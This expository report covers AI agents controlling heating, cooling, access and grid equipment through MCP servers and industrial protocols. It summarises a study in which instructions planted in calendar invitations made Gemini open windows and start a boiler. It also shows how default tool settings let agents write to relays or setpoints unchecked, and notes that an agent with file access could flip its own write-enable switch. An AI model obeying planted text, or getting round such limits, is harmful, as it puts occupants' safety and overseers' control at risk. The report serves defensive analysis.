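# Software agents that control physical infrastructure through APIs: cases, rules and criteria

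## How a software agent comes to move physical equipment

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, without a person directing each step. Most of what agents do stays inside computers, such as writing code, searching the web and filling in forms. But computers have controlled boilers, pumps, batteries and laboratory instruments for decades, and many of these devices now accept instructions from outside programs through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program can use to control another program or a device. An agent with access to such an API can warm a building or stop a pump without a robot body, and it may do so from a data centre in another country.

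Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology counts building management, fire control and door-access systems as OT, so an ordinary office block, like a factory, contains a good deal of it.

### The control chain

The lowest level of the chain from a software agent to physical equipment consists of sensors, controllers and actuators. In a heated room, a sensor turns the air temperature into an electrical signal. A controller compares this reading with a target value, the setpoint, and signals an actuator to open or close a valve on the hot-water pipe. An actuator is any device that turns a signal into a physical change, so motors, relays and breakers are actuators too. If the room is at 19 °C and the setpoint is 21 °C, the controller opens the valve further, then gradually closes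 it as the room approaches 21 °C. In industry, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a computer that reads sensors and drives actuators according to a fixed program, repeating the cycle many times a second. Buildings use smaller, cheaper controllers for the same job.

Plants use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software so that operators can watch and command many controllers without walking to each one to change a setpoint. In an office block, the building management system does the same job. The next layer up is site software, which schedules production and stores years of readings. The business network sits above that, with email, accounts and a connection to the internet.

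The usual way to describe these layers is the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other government agencies use the model to sort present and possible uses of AI. The table below follows their levels and adds an office building as an example.

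| Purdue level | What sits there | In an office building | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Room thermometer, hot-water valve | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | Controller for one floor's heating | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, operators' screens | Building management system | Early warning of equipment faults |
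| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production software, stored readings | Energy records for the whole site | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Office computers, cloud services | AI agents and language models that improve business processes |

The agencies write that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the OT network. This split makes engineering sense because a language model can take seconds to answer, while a control loop may have only milliseconds. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such models in control systems, concludes that this delay confines them to decisions on a scale of seconds to minutes.

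But a program can send commands to equipment at a lower level than the one it runs on. *Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes a demonstrator in which a workstation is connected directly to a Siemens S7-1500, an industrial PLC, and a language model can read and write four of the PLC's parameters, including a motor speed and a temperature. The model can run on a local server or in the cloud, and in both cases there is no SCADA layer between the typed request and the controller. The agencies' placement is a fair description of where language models usually run, but an owner can infer very little from it about which equipment those models can control.

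### From a sentence to a command

Each part of the chain has its own command formats. Modbus, an old industrial protocol, treats a device as a set of numbered registers, so writing 40 to one register might open a valve to 40 per cent. BACnet does a similar job in buildings but uses typed objects instead of registers. OPC UA arranges a machine's data and functions in a tree of objects, variables and methods. A program starts one of the machine's skills by calling the matching method, as *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) explains.

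A language model produces text, which a valve controller cannot act on directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools and data to AI models, connects the two. Someone who wants an agent to run a boiler sets up an MCP server, a small program that holds the connection to the boiler and publishes a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that formally specifies the tool's inputs. The application that hosts the model (the client) requests this list and passes it to the model. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, the client sends the call, and the server translates it into BACnet or Modbus and returns the result. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled" because a model can find and invoke them automatically. A tool that sends commands to a boiler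 has the same basic form as one that reports the weather, and any further label on how a tool behaves is optional.

Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *IndustriConnect*, built adapters of this kind for ten industrial protocols and tested those for Modbus, OPC UA and the messaging protocol MQTT. Their simulated plant had registers for valve position, heater power and conveyor speed. All 480 runs under normal conditions succeeded, mostly within a few milliseconds. This is good evidence that the translation works, but the team scripted the tool calls in advance and never connected real equipment, so the tests don't show what a model would choose to write to the registers.

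Suppliers have begun to offer the same link as a product. Inductive Automation, which makes the Ignition SCADA platform, announced a module that gives AI systems access to live plant data, configuration management and design tools through MCP. The first version, *MCP Module Early Access*, is limited in scope and mainly connects OT data with outside language models. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* integration lets an app such as ChatGPT or Claude control the devices in a home, using the tools that the owner allows. Du and Chan remark that text-only models rarely move physical hardware on their own. This is true in that somebody has to install the adapter first, but doing so now takes a line or two at a command prompt.

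A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March describes four risk hints that an MCP server can attach to a tool: whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether a client can safely repeat the call, and whether the tool deals with an open world of outside entities. None of the four records whether a call moves equipment, so deleting a spreadsheet and shutting a cooling valve can carry the same hints. A tool without hints counts by default as one that writes and may be destructive, but clients vary in how strictly they honour the defaults, and the post states that hints "aren't enforcement". A supplier could add a private label meaning "this moves a valve", but off-the-shelf clients would ignore it because they would not recognise it.

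### One command, step by step

Suppose that at six on a January evening, the facilities manager of an office block with an electric boiler asks an agent to cut that night's energy bill. The agent can browse the web and use *BACnet MCP Server*, a free package on PyPI whose only writing tool, `write_property`, can change a value on any BACnet device it can reach.

1. The manager gives the instruction, and gives it without limits. A few more words ("keep the offices above 17 °C") might have changed everything that follows. Earlier still, the owner could have declined to connect the agent to the heating, or connected it through a server that only reads.

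2. The agent reads the tariff on the supplier's website and finds that electricity costs twice as much until midnight. Nothing physical has happened yet. The page is a way in for an attacker, though: language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from instructions that somebody has planted in a web page. A careful client could demand approval for every write once the agent has read outside material. The MCP post describes that defence as something a future hint could make possible.

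3. The agent selects `write_property` and fills in the device's address, the object `analogValue,1` and the new value, 15. The model might have stopped here of its own accord and asked whether anyone was working late. The server could have withheld the tool, because the specification lets the list vary with the caller's permissions. And the client could have shown the manager a confirmation prompt. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but leaves this as a "should". A prompt that reads "write 15 to analogValue,1" is in any case only useful to a manager who knows that this object holds the third floor's temperature setpoint.

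4. The server receives the call. Here the specification is stricter: servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. What counts as valid is up to whoever wrote the server. Xavier and colleagues gave their Modbus adapter a switch that disables writing and a check that rejects any number outside the range 0 to 65,535, which is all that a register can hold. A setpoint of 15 would pass that check. So would a setpoint of 0. A server could also look for a suspicious run of calls, but it would have to keep its own record, since the July revision of the protocol did away with sessions and each request now travels by itself, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post explains.

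5. The write crosses from the office network to the building's control network. A firewall between the two could drop it. If the write gets through, the floor's controller might still refuse it, provided that the installer set a lowest permitted setpoint.

6. The controller compares the room's 20 °C with the new target of 15 °C and closes the valve. It is working perfectly. What could still overrule it is an interlock, a rule enforced by equipment that blocks an action while a dangerous condition holds: a frost thermostat, say, with its own wires to the valve. That thermostat is an independent limit, a protection that bounds what equipment can do and that the agent has no means of changing.

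7. The valve shuts and the floor cools. A low-temperature alarm may ring. A cleaner may complain, and somebody may go down and open the valve by hand.

Most of these possible stops test whether the caller has permission or whether the message has the right form, and this call passed both tests. Only a few respond to what happens to the room: a manager who understands the prompt, a sensible lower limit in the controller, the frost thermostat, and the people on the third floor. An owner who installs the package and accepts the defaults has arranged for none of these, though some will exist anyway because a heating engineer installed them years ago for other reasons.

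### Four degrees of involvement

The agent in the example changed a setpoint. It could instead have only advised a person, and with other tools it could have commanded an actuator or rewritten the control program. These four degrees of control differ in how much of the ordinary control system remains between the agent and the equipment. A higher degree does not necessarily mean greater harm, because a wrong setpoint on a chemical reactor is far worse than a wrong command to a lamp.

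An agent that only advises leaves the whole chain of control in place. In July, Emerson (2026) introduced five agents for power and water plants, for tasks such as explaining alarms and tracing the causes of faults. They analyse conditions in the background and recommend improvements, while the operators stay in command. But if an operator approves every recommendation without reading it, the agent is in effect controlling the plant, even though its software has not changed.

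Changing a setpoint leaves the controller in charge of the actuator. Du and Chan give this arrangement a mathematical form, which in simplified notation is

*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*); θ(*t*ₖ)).

Here *x* is the measured state, such as the room temperature, *u* is the signal to the valve, κ is the controller's fixed rule, and θ is the value the language model last supplied, at time *t*ₖ. This value is θ = θ\* + δ, where θ\* is the value the model should have chosen and δ is its error. If κ responds smoothly to θ, the error changes the valve signal by at most *L*·|δ|, where *L* is a constant of the controller. A bounded error in the setpoint therefore produces a bounded disturbance, and engineers have long known how to keep a loop stable under bounded disturbances. Du and Chan present this as a design template and say that it is not a theorem.

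The template provides only limited safety, because stability means that the room settles near the setpoint, whether or not that setpoint is safe. If the setpoint is 5 °C, a stable controller will keep the room near 5 °C all night. The setpoint also stays in force between calls. In Du and Chan's model, a failed call leaves the previous value in place, so if the agent crashes, loses its connection or is switched off after writing 15 °C, the controller keeps holding 15 °C rather than restoring the heating.

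An agent that commands an actuator bypasses the rule κ and supplies *u* itself. The same agent may also control setpoints. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a language model received the control objective, some past examples and the current sensor readings at every time step, and answered with an action such as a thermostat setting (a setpoint) or a fan setting (an actuator). The BACnet package provides one tool for both. Its documentation suggests asking the agent to write 42 to an analog value, an object that often stores a setpoint, and to set binary output 3 to true, which usually switches a relay. An owner who grants the tool so that an agent can adjust the thermostat therefore also gives it access to the relay.

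An agent that can rewrite a control program can change the rules the equipment follows. S-Tier Building Automation's *STier MCP Server* connects agents to Niagara 4, a platform for building controls. The same list of tools lets an agent read trends, write 72.5 to an air handler's supply-temperature setpoint, and create, rewire or delete the "wire sheets" that hold the building's control logic. Writing is off by default when the server manages several stations, but the settings for a single station have no switch to disable it. Because an agent with these tools can remove a setpoint's lower limit instead of staying within it, this degree of control deserves separate treatment even where the agent rarely uses it.

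Du and Chan order language-model systems by how firmly engineers can guarantee their behaviour, with writing control programs at the safe end and direct control of actuators at the other. In the program-writing systems they have in mind, a model drafts PLC code offline, and verification software checks it before it goes near a plant. The S-Tier tools edit the logic on the station, and the tool list contains no verification step. Du and Chan's ordering is therefore compatible with the one above, because the deciding factor is whether anything checks a new program before it runs. The CISA guidance draws a coarser line between passive systems that recommend and active ones that influence control directly, with a separate caution for AI that updates control logic.

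### Bodies, purposes and models

Safety rules for robots and vehicles apply to a machine that somebody built, sold and set moving among people. Rules for software AI apply to a purpose, such as screening job applicants, or to a model, such as one above a certain scale. The agent that shut the valve fits none of these categories well. The physical equipment was a valve and a controller, which met whatever rules applied when the installer fitted them and did not malfunction on the night. The agent's purpose was to save money on electricity, and its model is a general one used mostly to draft letters for other customers. Each part can meet the rules that apply to it without anyone having to examine the combination, which is what cooled the third floor.

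Policy writing on "embodied AI" can overlook software agents that control physical equipment. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) set out to map the physical, informational, economic and social risks of AI that acts in the world, and to check them against US, EU and UK law. They define embodied AI as systems "grounded in the physical world" that learn through perception and action. They place these systems in the overlap between classical robots and agentic AI, and treat the rest of agentic AI as software without a body, such as chatbots and virtual assistants. A software agent that controls heating falls into this second group, yet they write that virtual AI can cause harm "but not directly in the physical world". Their discussion of laws on physical harm covers vehicles, drones and robots, a choice they explain by the lack of existing rules for virtual agents.

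The heating agent and the model inside a humanoid robot both move equipment by sending messages. The heating agent sent its message to a valve from another manufacturer, and the robot's motor controllers may well come from another manufacturer too. A defender of the definition could argue that the heating agent therefore did not act "directly", but the same argument would apply to the robot's model. The difference is that somebody assembled the robot's parts and sold them as one product, which affects who should be held responsible for harm but not how the harm happens.

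The opening words of the definition could also be read to include a building as the agent's body, with thermometers for senses and valves for limbs. The rest of the paper does not fit that reading well, because the physical risks it describes come from machines that hit, cut and bump into people, and it lists mobility among the features that set embodied AI apart. That boundary is sensible for a paper about robots, and Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they describe extend those of non-embodied systems. They also note that virtual AI can gather data about the physical world from fixed points such as security cameras, but they have no matching entry for fixed actuators, such as a valve on a hot-water pipe.

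## Building controls: agents that set heating, cooling and access

Google handed the cooling of several data centres to an AI system in 2018. The handover grew out of an advisory system, whose recommendations people vetted and carried out. DeepMind (2016), Google's AI laboratory, had reported that machine learning cut the energy used for cooling at one site by 40 per cent. The operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the load over more machines rather than fewer, but found vetting and implementing them laborious. They asked whether the software could achieve similar savings without their involvement.

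*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI system that controls data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use. The system drops any action whose effect is too uncertain, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies a list of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checks this choice against a second set of constraints before acting on it. If the AI violates a constraint, the plant falls back to a neutral state, and operators can return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time.

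The local check matters most here because it is a fully independent limit that works even when the model is wrong. A bad prediction can waste energy within the boundaries the operators set, but it cannot move the plant outside them.

Google put the saving at about 30 per cent on average, up from 12 per cent at launch nine months earlier. The figure comes from comparing the energy used per ton of cooling before and after the AI took over, not from a controlled trial. It doesn't show that direct control did worse than the advice given in 2016, because the set-ups differed and Google had deliberately narrowed the range in which the new system could act. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can expect at their own sites.

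### The same method in ordinary buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better test at two sites that Google did not own, a university's chiller plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The AI and a rule-based controller from Trane, a building controls supplier that collaborated on the work, ran on alternate days so that both operated in similar weather. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. These savings are far smaller than Google's and easier to believe, because the AI was compared with a competent controller under similar conditions.

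The paper also gives the selection rule. At each step the system draws 100,000 candidate actions, each a list of twelve settings, such as a water temperature or whether a piece of equipment is on. A group of neural networks then predicts what each candidate would do. For a limit *u* on some measured quantity *c*, the system keeps candidate *a* only if

μ_c(*a*) + α·σ_c(*a*) ≤ *u*,

where μ_c is the average prediction, σ_c is the spread between the networks' predictions, and α sets how much caution that spread should buy. Among the survivors it usually takes the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. Occasionally it does the reverse and favours a candidate on which the networks disagree, in order to collect data.

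The system only generates candidate settings within their limits, so those limits always hold. Keeping the building's response within limits depends on the prediction being right. Luo and colleagues found this impossible to guarantee and adjusted the system by hand where necessary. Trane's building management system also checked each action and could alter it before it reached the chillers.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses these two trials as its case for learned control of commercial cooling, but notes that two field experiments are not a broad, lasting rollout. Neither these systems nor Google's contained a language model. They all chose from a fixed set of settings, and none could read and follow a stranger's instructions on a web page.

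### What suppliers offer now

Data centres have gone furthest in giving agents control. Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, now heads Phaidra. GeekWire reports that the company is testing and deploying AI cooling with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. In a March announcement about its own product, Phaidra (2026) said that its agents manage liquid cooling on production Nvidia hardware and respond to a surge in computing before the heat builds up.

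Adoption is slower in office buildings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Honeywell Technologies launches a 'brain behind the building' with Nvidia and Dell*, reports that Honeywell's new agents have manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous modes, but that the company has not switched on the autonomous mode. Its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, expects people to stay in the loop for perhaps two or three years, after which customers will decide. He also said he would not deploy the agents without Honeywell's control system in place. A pilot covering about 900 pieces of equipment at Nvidia's headquarters in California identified possible energy savings of close to 10 per cent, which nobody has yet achieved.

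The pilot also touched access control. Venkatarayalu said that 90 to 95 per cent of the alarms in the building's security and access system were false, and that eight or nine people per shift spent their time clearing them. Honeywell trained a model to separate real alarms from noise, and operators can open each alarm and mark whether they agree. A model that sorts alarms doesn't lock or unlock anything. But if it files a forced door under noise, the door stays open, so this kind of advice has physical consequences even when no command leaves the software. (Honeywell's headline result, up to 90 per cent fewer unnecessary alerts, refers to the building management system and not to the doors.)

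Other products are designed only to give advice. R-Zero's software reads data from a building's management system and ranks ways to save energy. According to Climate Control News' *Adding AI layer to BMS* (2026), the company signed up 5.5 million square feet of buildings in about three months.

### A language model in a Yokohama office

In *Office-in-the-Loop*, Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could choose the heating settings of a working office. The team, led from Mitsubishi Electric, rented a 322-square-metre space in Yokohama with seven heating and cooling units. Thirty people took part, and an average of 18.6 were in the office each day. The trial ran from 15 January to 9 February and from 26 February to 8 March, probably in 2024, since the test days included 29 February.

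Every two hours during the working day, the software sent OpenAI's GPT-4 a prompt with the temperature near each unit, the current settings, an estimate of each unit's power use, the outdoor temperature and the sunlight. The prompt also included the workers' comfort votes, from −3 for cold to +3 for hot, and the results of earlier settings. In one variant, a vision model added a description of a floor map that showed where people were and which areas were warm. GPT-4 answered with a temperature for each unit or an instruction to turn it off. Because the answers varied, the team sent each prompt ten times and used the most common answer. Human operators checked the settings, and people entered them by hand.

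| Control method | Electricity per day | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode at a fixed 23 °C | 82.4 kWh | 1.18 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 kWh (48% less) | 0.87 (26% less) |
| GPT-4 with the floor map | 53.6 kWh (35% less) | 0.87 (26% less) |

The discomfort score is the root mean square of the votes, averaged over the day, so a lower score means more people felt neither hot nor cold. A regression that allowed for outdoor temperature and the number of people present still gave savings of about 50 and 38 kWh a day, so weather does not explain the result.

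A simple rule, such as heating to 20 °C and reducing the heating after lunch, might have saved much of the same electricity as GPT-4, but the trial did not test one. The baseline held 23 °C all day, while GPT-4 often chose 20 °C and switched units off once the room had warmed up. On 7 March, it had four of the seven units off by the end of the day. The comfort result is also weaker than it looks. Few people voted early in the morning, some areas produced hardly any votes, and participants were unlikely to have been blind to the settings, because the system passed them to the office for someone to enter. Without the floor map, GPT-4 could also turn off a unit where people were sitting because none of them had voted. Adding the map used some more energy but let GPT-4 take account of people who had not voted.

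When agents control equipment, where the safety limit is set matters more than the size of the saving. The permitted range of 18 to 26 °C was stated in the prompt, and only the people who checked the output enforced it. Repeated runs on the same data typically differed by around 2 °C, depending on the model. The team later found that asking a model to justify its settings from the data brought a single run close to the average of ten. With Gemini 2.0, a single run was within half a degree of that average 92 per cent of the time. This shows that the settings were consistent, but they could still be wrong.

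Sawada and colleagues say automation would be desirable for a whole building, and suggest formatting the model's output so that a central control system can read it. This is a small software change, but it would remove the only check on the temperature range unless someone rebuilt that check in the controller.

### BACnet through an MCP server

Software agents can already connect to buildings that use BACnet. Each object on a BACnet device, such as a temperature reading or a relay, has properties, the most important being its present value. Programs mostly read and write these properties, and an MCP server can offer a model both operations as tools.

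The BACnet package on PyPI, which the heating example used, offers both tools as soon as somebody installs it. An owner can list devices in a file under names such as "Boiler" and "Valve", so that a prompt needs no network address. Authentication is optional. The server's code gives every input of the writing tool a default, so if the owner has configured a device and a model calls the tool with nothing filled in, the tool writes 1.0 to the device's first analog value. On a controller that keeps its temperature setpoint there, the call would request one degree.

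BACnet has a partial defence. Many objects that accept commands have sixteen priority slots, and the device acts on the command in the highest slot in use. The standard reserves the top two slots for life safety and puts a human operator's manual command at level 8. A write without a priority goes to level 16, the lowest. The package's writing tool has no input for priority, so unless its code adds a priority, a fire system or a technician's override will outrank the agent. But the slots rank commands by purpose and do not identify the sender. The common form of BACnet does not authenticate senders, though a newer variant, BACnet Secure Connect, requires certificates from devices.

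The *trane-mcp* server, listed in Glama's directory of MCP servers, instead blocks writes by default. It connects agents to Trane's building controllers through eight tools. Seven only read data, such as equipment lists, alarms and schedules. The eighth changes a setpoint, and it works only after the operator changes a configuration value from false to true. The reason given in the tool's description is that writes "change real HVAC behavior in real buildings" (HVAC is heating, ventilation and air conditioning). This tool can change only setpoints, while the BACnet package's tool can also write to relays.

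This is a better default, because an owner who never considers the question gets a server that cannot change anything. However, the listing describes no temperature limits or approval of individual changes once the operator has enabled writes. The switch is also a setting on the computer that runs the server. An agent that can only call the eight tools cannot change it, but one that can also edit files and restart programs on that computer might be able to, and then the switch is no longer an independent limit.

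Systems integrators have the most reason to care. These firms connect equipment from different makers and hand the owner a working building. There is little direct evidence of what they think. Habchi, a software engineer, published a read-only BACnet server this year and described it on the forum of Project Haystack, a group that standardises labels for building data. Julio Chinchilla, whose company sells a way to limit what AI may command, replied that liability for writes "is exactly what integrators will worry about". Habchi guessed that they would want fixed limits, a chance to approve a proposed change before it goes out, and an easy way to undo it. Neither man is an integrator, and Chinchilla has a commercial interest in the concern he raised.

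The worry is still plausible. If an agent sets a floor to 5 °C and a pipe bursts, the controller's maker can show that the controller did as instructed. The BACnet package's MIT licence disclaims liability. The integrator who connected the two is local, insured and under contract to the owner.

### An invitation that opened the windows

In the heating example, an attacker's text could have come from a web page. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed the same weakness in Google's Gemini assistant, which people already had on their phones. The researchers sent calendar invitations containing planted instructions to an account that used Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation and treated the planted text as a request. It then used its link to Google Home to open the flat's windows, start the boiler and switch the lights.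 The researchers used only their own accounts.

The researchers rated the risk with a method adapted from car security, which combines an attack's impact and likelihood. All three actions received the highest likelihood score because an attacker needed only an ordinary computer, moderate skill and the victim's email address. Opening the windows received the highest overall rating, "critical". The boiler and the lights received "high", two steps lower.

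The windows got the top rating because of privacy. On safety alone they scored "severe", since a burglar might climb in, and the method's matrix would have rated that only "very high". The boiler got the same safety score as the lamps, because the scale treats starting a boiler as having a negligible effect on the home. That may well be right for a water heater with a working thermostat, but it would be wrong for one without, and the scale doesn't record the difference.

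The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers to detect planted instructions, and it says it deployed these to all users before the paper came out. Nassi and colleagues calculate that good defences would lower the risk to medium for the windows and to low for the boiler and lights. They based this calculation on their own list of defences and did not test it by attacking Google's repaired assistant. A confirmation prompt should work better here than in the office block, because anyone can understand a question about opening the bedroom window.

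These accounts from Google, Trane, Mitsubishi Electric and Honeywell include no real accident that an AI system caused through a building's controls. This is weak evidence of safety, because most of the accounts come from people describing their own systems, and a problem such as a floor being too cold for one night is rarely made public.

### What the equipment rules ask

IEC 60730 is the main international standard for automatic electrical controls, such as thermostats, valve actuators and burner controls. It sorts control functions into three classes by their role in safety. Safety does not depend on class A functions, such as the temperature control in an ordinary room thermostat. Class B functions, such as thermal cut-outs, keep equipment from running unsafely. Class C functions prevent special hazards such as explosion, for example by shutting off the gas when a burner's flame goes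 out. The higher the class, the more faults the device must survive, including faults in its software.

Under the standard, data that a control exchanges with outside devices, including commands, must not compromise its class B or class C functions. A boiler that meets this requirement should not overheat, no matter who or what switched it on. The standard does not protect the setpoint in this way, on the assumption that nothing dangerous depends on it.

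IEC 60335, which covers household appliances, comes closer to distinguishing between senders. It defines remote operation as control by a command that can be sent from out of sight of the appliance. Unless the appliance can run unattended without hazard, somebody must first set a control on the appliance itself to allow remote operation. The rule concerns whether anyone is there to see what happens, so it treats a person on a train and an agent in a data centre alike.

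Building codes mostly regulate the design of a building or the conditions inside it. The International Building Code, the model for most US codes, allows some exit doors to have electric locks that a sensor releases. These doors must have a manual release beside them that cuts power to the lock without going through the other electronics. An agent that controls the lock could keep people out, but anyone inside should still be able to leave. During the heating season, New York City requires landlords to heat flats to at least 68 °F (20 °C) in the daytime when it is below 55 °F outside. A landlord whose agent chose 60 °F under those conditions would break the rule, just as if the landlord had set the temperature by hand.

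These provisions apply whether a person, a timer or a language model issued the command. This works well for cut-outs and exit doors, because a protection that works against every sender doesn't need to recognise an agent. But the provisions leave much ordinary control uncovered. A class A setpoint may be the only thing keeping a vaccine store cold or an elderly tenant warm. The classification also treats each thermostat separately, so it doesn't account for thousands changing together and shifting the load on a grid. EU law leaves a similar gap by excluding systems that only optimise. The office agent that set the temperature to 15 °C on a January evening would have complied with IEC 60730 at every step, even if it had chosen 5 °C.

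## Electricity: dispatch software, batteries and data-centre load

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so generators must always produce as much power as customers are using. North American grids run at 60 hertz, and their large generators turn in step with that frequency. When customers suddenly use less power, the generators speed up and the frequency rises, and it falls when customers use more. If the frequency moves too far from 60 hertz, protective relays start to disconnect power plants or customers. A hundred thousand thermostats that change settings at the same time can therefore disturb a grid, even if each change is trivial in its own building.

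The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If load falls by Δ*P* megawatts, the frequency rises by about

Δ*f* = Δ*P* / β,

where β, the frequency response, is the number of megawatts it takes to shift the frequency by one hertz. On 22 July 2026, data centres in Virginia stopped drawing about 3,800 MW from the grid within roughly a minute. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reported that the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. (Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois.) That makes β about 3,800 / 0.092, or 41,000 MW per hertz. By the same arithmetic, a 100 MW data centre that dropped its whole load would raise the frequency by 0.0024 Hz, which nobody would notice. On an island grid with a hundredth of the response, it would raise the frequency by 0.24 Hz, enough to worry the operators. These are rough figures, because the frequency was not exactly 60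 Hz beforehand and β depends on which plants are running.

Moving computing work to another city doesn't change total electricity demand, but it changes how much power each line carries. Power divides among the available lines according to their electrical properties, regardless of contracts. Suppose a scheduler moves 100 MW of computing load, and 40 per cent of the power for it flows through a line with 30 MW of spare capacity. That line carries 40 MW more, which puts it 10 MW over its limit, even though nobody sent a command to any grid device.

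A battery bid is in effect a conditional setpoint, although it takes the form of a financial message. The owner's software offers the market 50 MW from six o'clock at a certain price. If the market operator accepts, it sends back a dispatch instruction, and the battery discharges at 50 MW.

### Advice in the control room

Grid operators mostly use language-model agents to read and sort information. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, Khuhro describes a group of agents now in production at California ISO, the state's main grid operator, which also oversees reliability across much of the western US. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system. The agents review owners' requests to take a power line or plant out of service. Each night they check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies. Another agent watches critical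 outages and raises alerts as conditions change. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the decisions.

Khuhro's account comes from an industry panel in July, where someone asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that people remain as a second line of defence, which works only if they still look at unflagged requests. Reviewing outages takes about 40 hours of analysts' time a day, and analysts will probably do less of this checking as the agents save more of that time.

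Other tools also only give advice. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) offers an assistant called aLLarMa that answers operators' plain-English questions about alarms. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool that runs on a local model. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as a source of real-time recommendations for grid operators. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has built a more technically advanced system, whose agents call conventional power-flow programs through MCP and can rerun a safety analysis on an action before recommending it.

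The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the mandatory reliability standards for the bulk grid, has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper treats these tools as support for human operators. It is guidance, so utilities are not required to follow it.

Dispatch has been automatic for years without agents. In US wholesale markets, an optimisation program typically recalculates power plants' targets every five minutes and sends them out electronically. Engineers can inspect that program's equations and constraints, which they cannot do with a language model. Nevertheless, the page for Glama's *IntelliGrid EnergyPlus MCP Server*, a building simulation, also advertises a connector that would let agents communicate with grid equipment. The page lists 46 tools across eight grid protocols, including some that substations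 use, and "dispatch" is one of the connector's five basic functions. The advertisement is not evidence that anybody has connected it to a live substation.

### Language models at the switches

*FLARE* (Subrahmanyam and Choudhary, 2026) tests in simulation what happens when language models choose which switches to operate on a feeder, a medium-voltage line that supplies a district. When part of a feeder fails, protective equipment isolates the damaged section, and customers beyond it lose power even though their wires are sound. Closing a "tie" switch can supply them from a neighbouring feeder, but may overload that feeder.

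The benchmark has 800 such faults, with operating conditions taken from measured German data. A model can request sensor readings and customer calls, send out a crew at a cost of 45 minutes, and carry out up to four switching operations within four simulated hours. Each case comes in five versions, in which the reports range from complete to sparse and full of errors while the grid itself stays the same. Five open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters took the test. The score is the normalised regret

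*R* = (*C* − *C*\*) / (*C*⁰ − *C*\*),

where *C* is the cost of the outage under the model's choices, *C*\* is the lowest cost that a search could find, and *C*⁰ is the cost of doing nothing. The cost counts undelivered energy and gives extra weight to businesses and industry. A score of 0 matches the best known plan, and a score of 1 is no better than leaving everyone in the dark.

The language models usually found an excellent plan but occasionally achieved almost nothing. Every model had a median regret of 0, and average regret ranged from 0.082 to 0.148. But in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, regret was at least 0.81 for the best model and 1 for the two weakest. Conventional methods did better on average. With noisy reports, two of them had average regrets of 0.054 and 0.060, compared with 0.089 for the best language model.

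A guard outside the model checked each proposed switching operation before it reached the simulated grid. Before a tie switch closed, the guard calculated the resulting flows and blocked the operation if a line would overload or the voltage would leave its permitted range. It rejected 15,706 actions, and a replay showed that 96.4 per cent of them would have caused a physical violation. In the main test, the models made roughly one unsafe proposal every five or six episodes, and none reached the simulated grid.

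This is strong evidence for an independent limit, but a large reservation is that the guard worked from the true state of the simulated network. A real utility with sensors at a third of its nodes doesn't have that information, so its guard would lack some of the same information as the agent. The models were also small and well behind the best available in 2026. A stronger model might fail less often, but a utility would still need to know how bad the model's rare failures are.

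Other experiments revealed different weaknesses. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), four agents generally did well on three planning tasks, but in one task they put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt mentioned cost first. They also overlooked a line whose failure would have left the grid with no workable solution. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) reports that an untuned model's actions failed a full power-flow calculation in half of the scenarios. Training on examples cut the failures to a small fraction, but an ordinary neural network failed least. *RestoreBench* (2026) used 46 grid snapshots that had to be corrected before the power-flow calculation had a solution. Agents generally repaired more snapshots than plain chatbots, although some runs ended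 in invalid actions or timeouts.

### Batteries and virtual power plants

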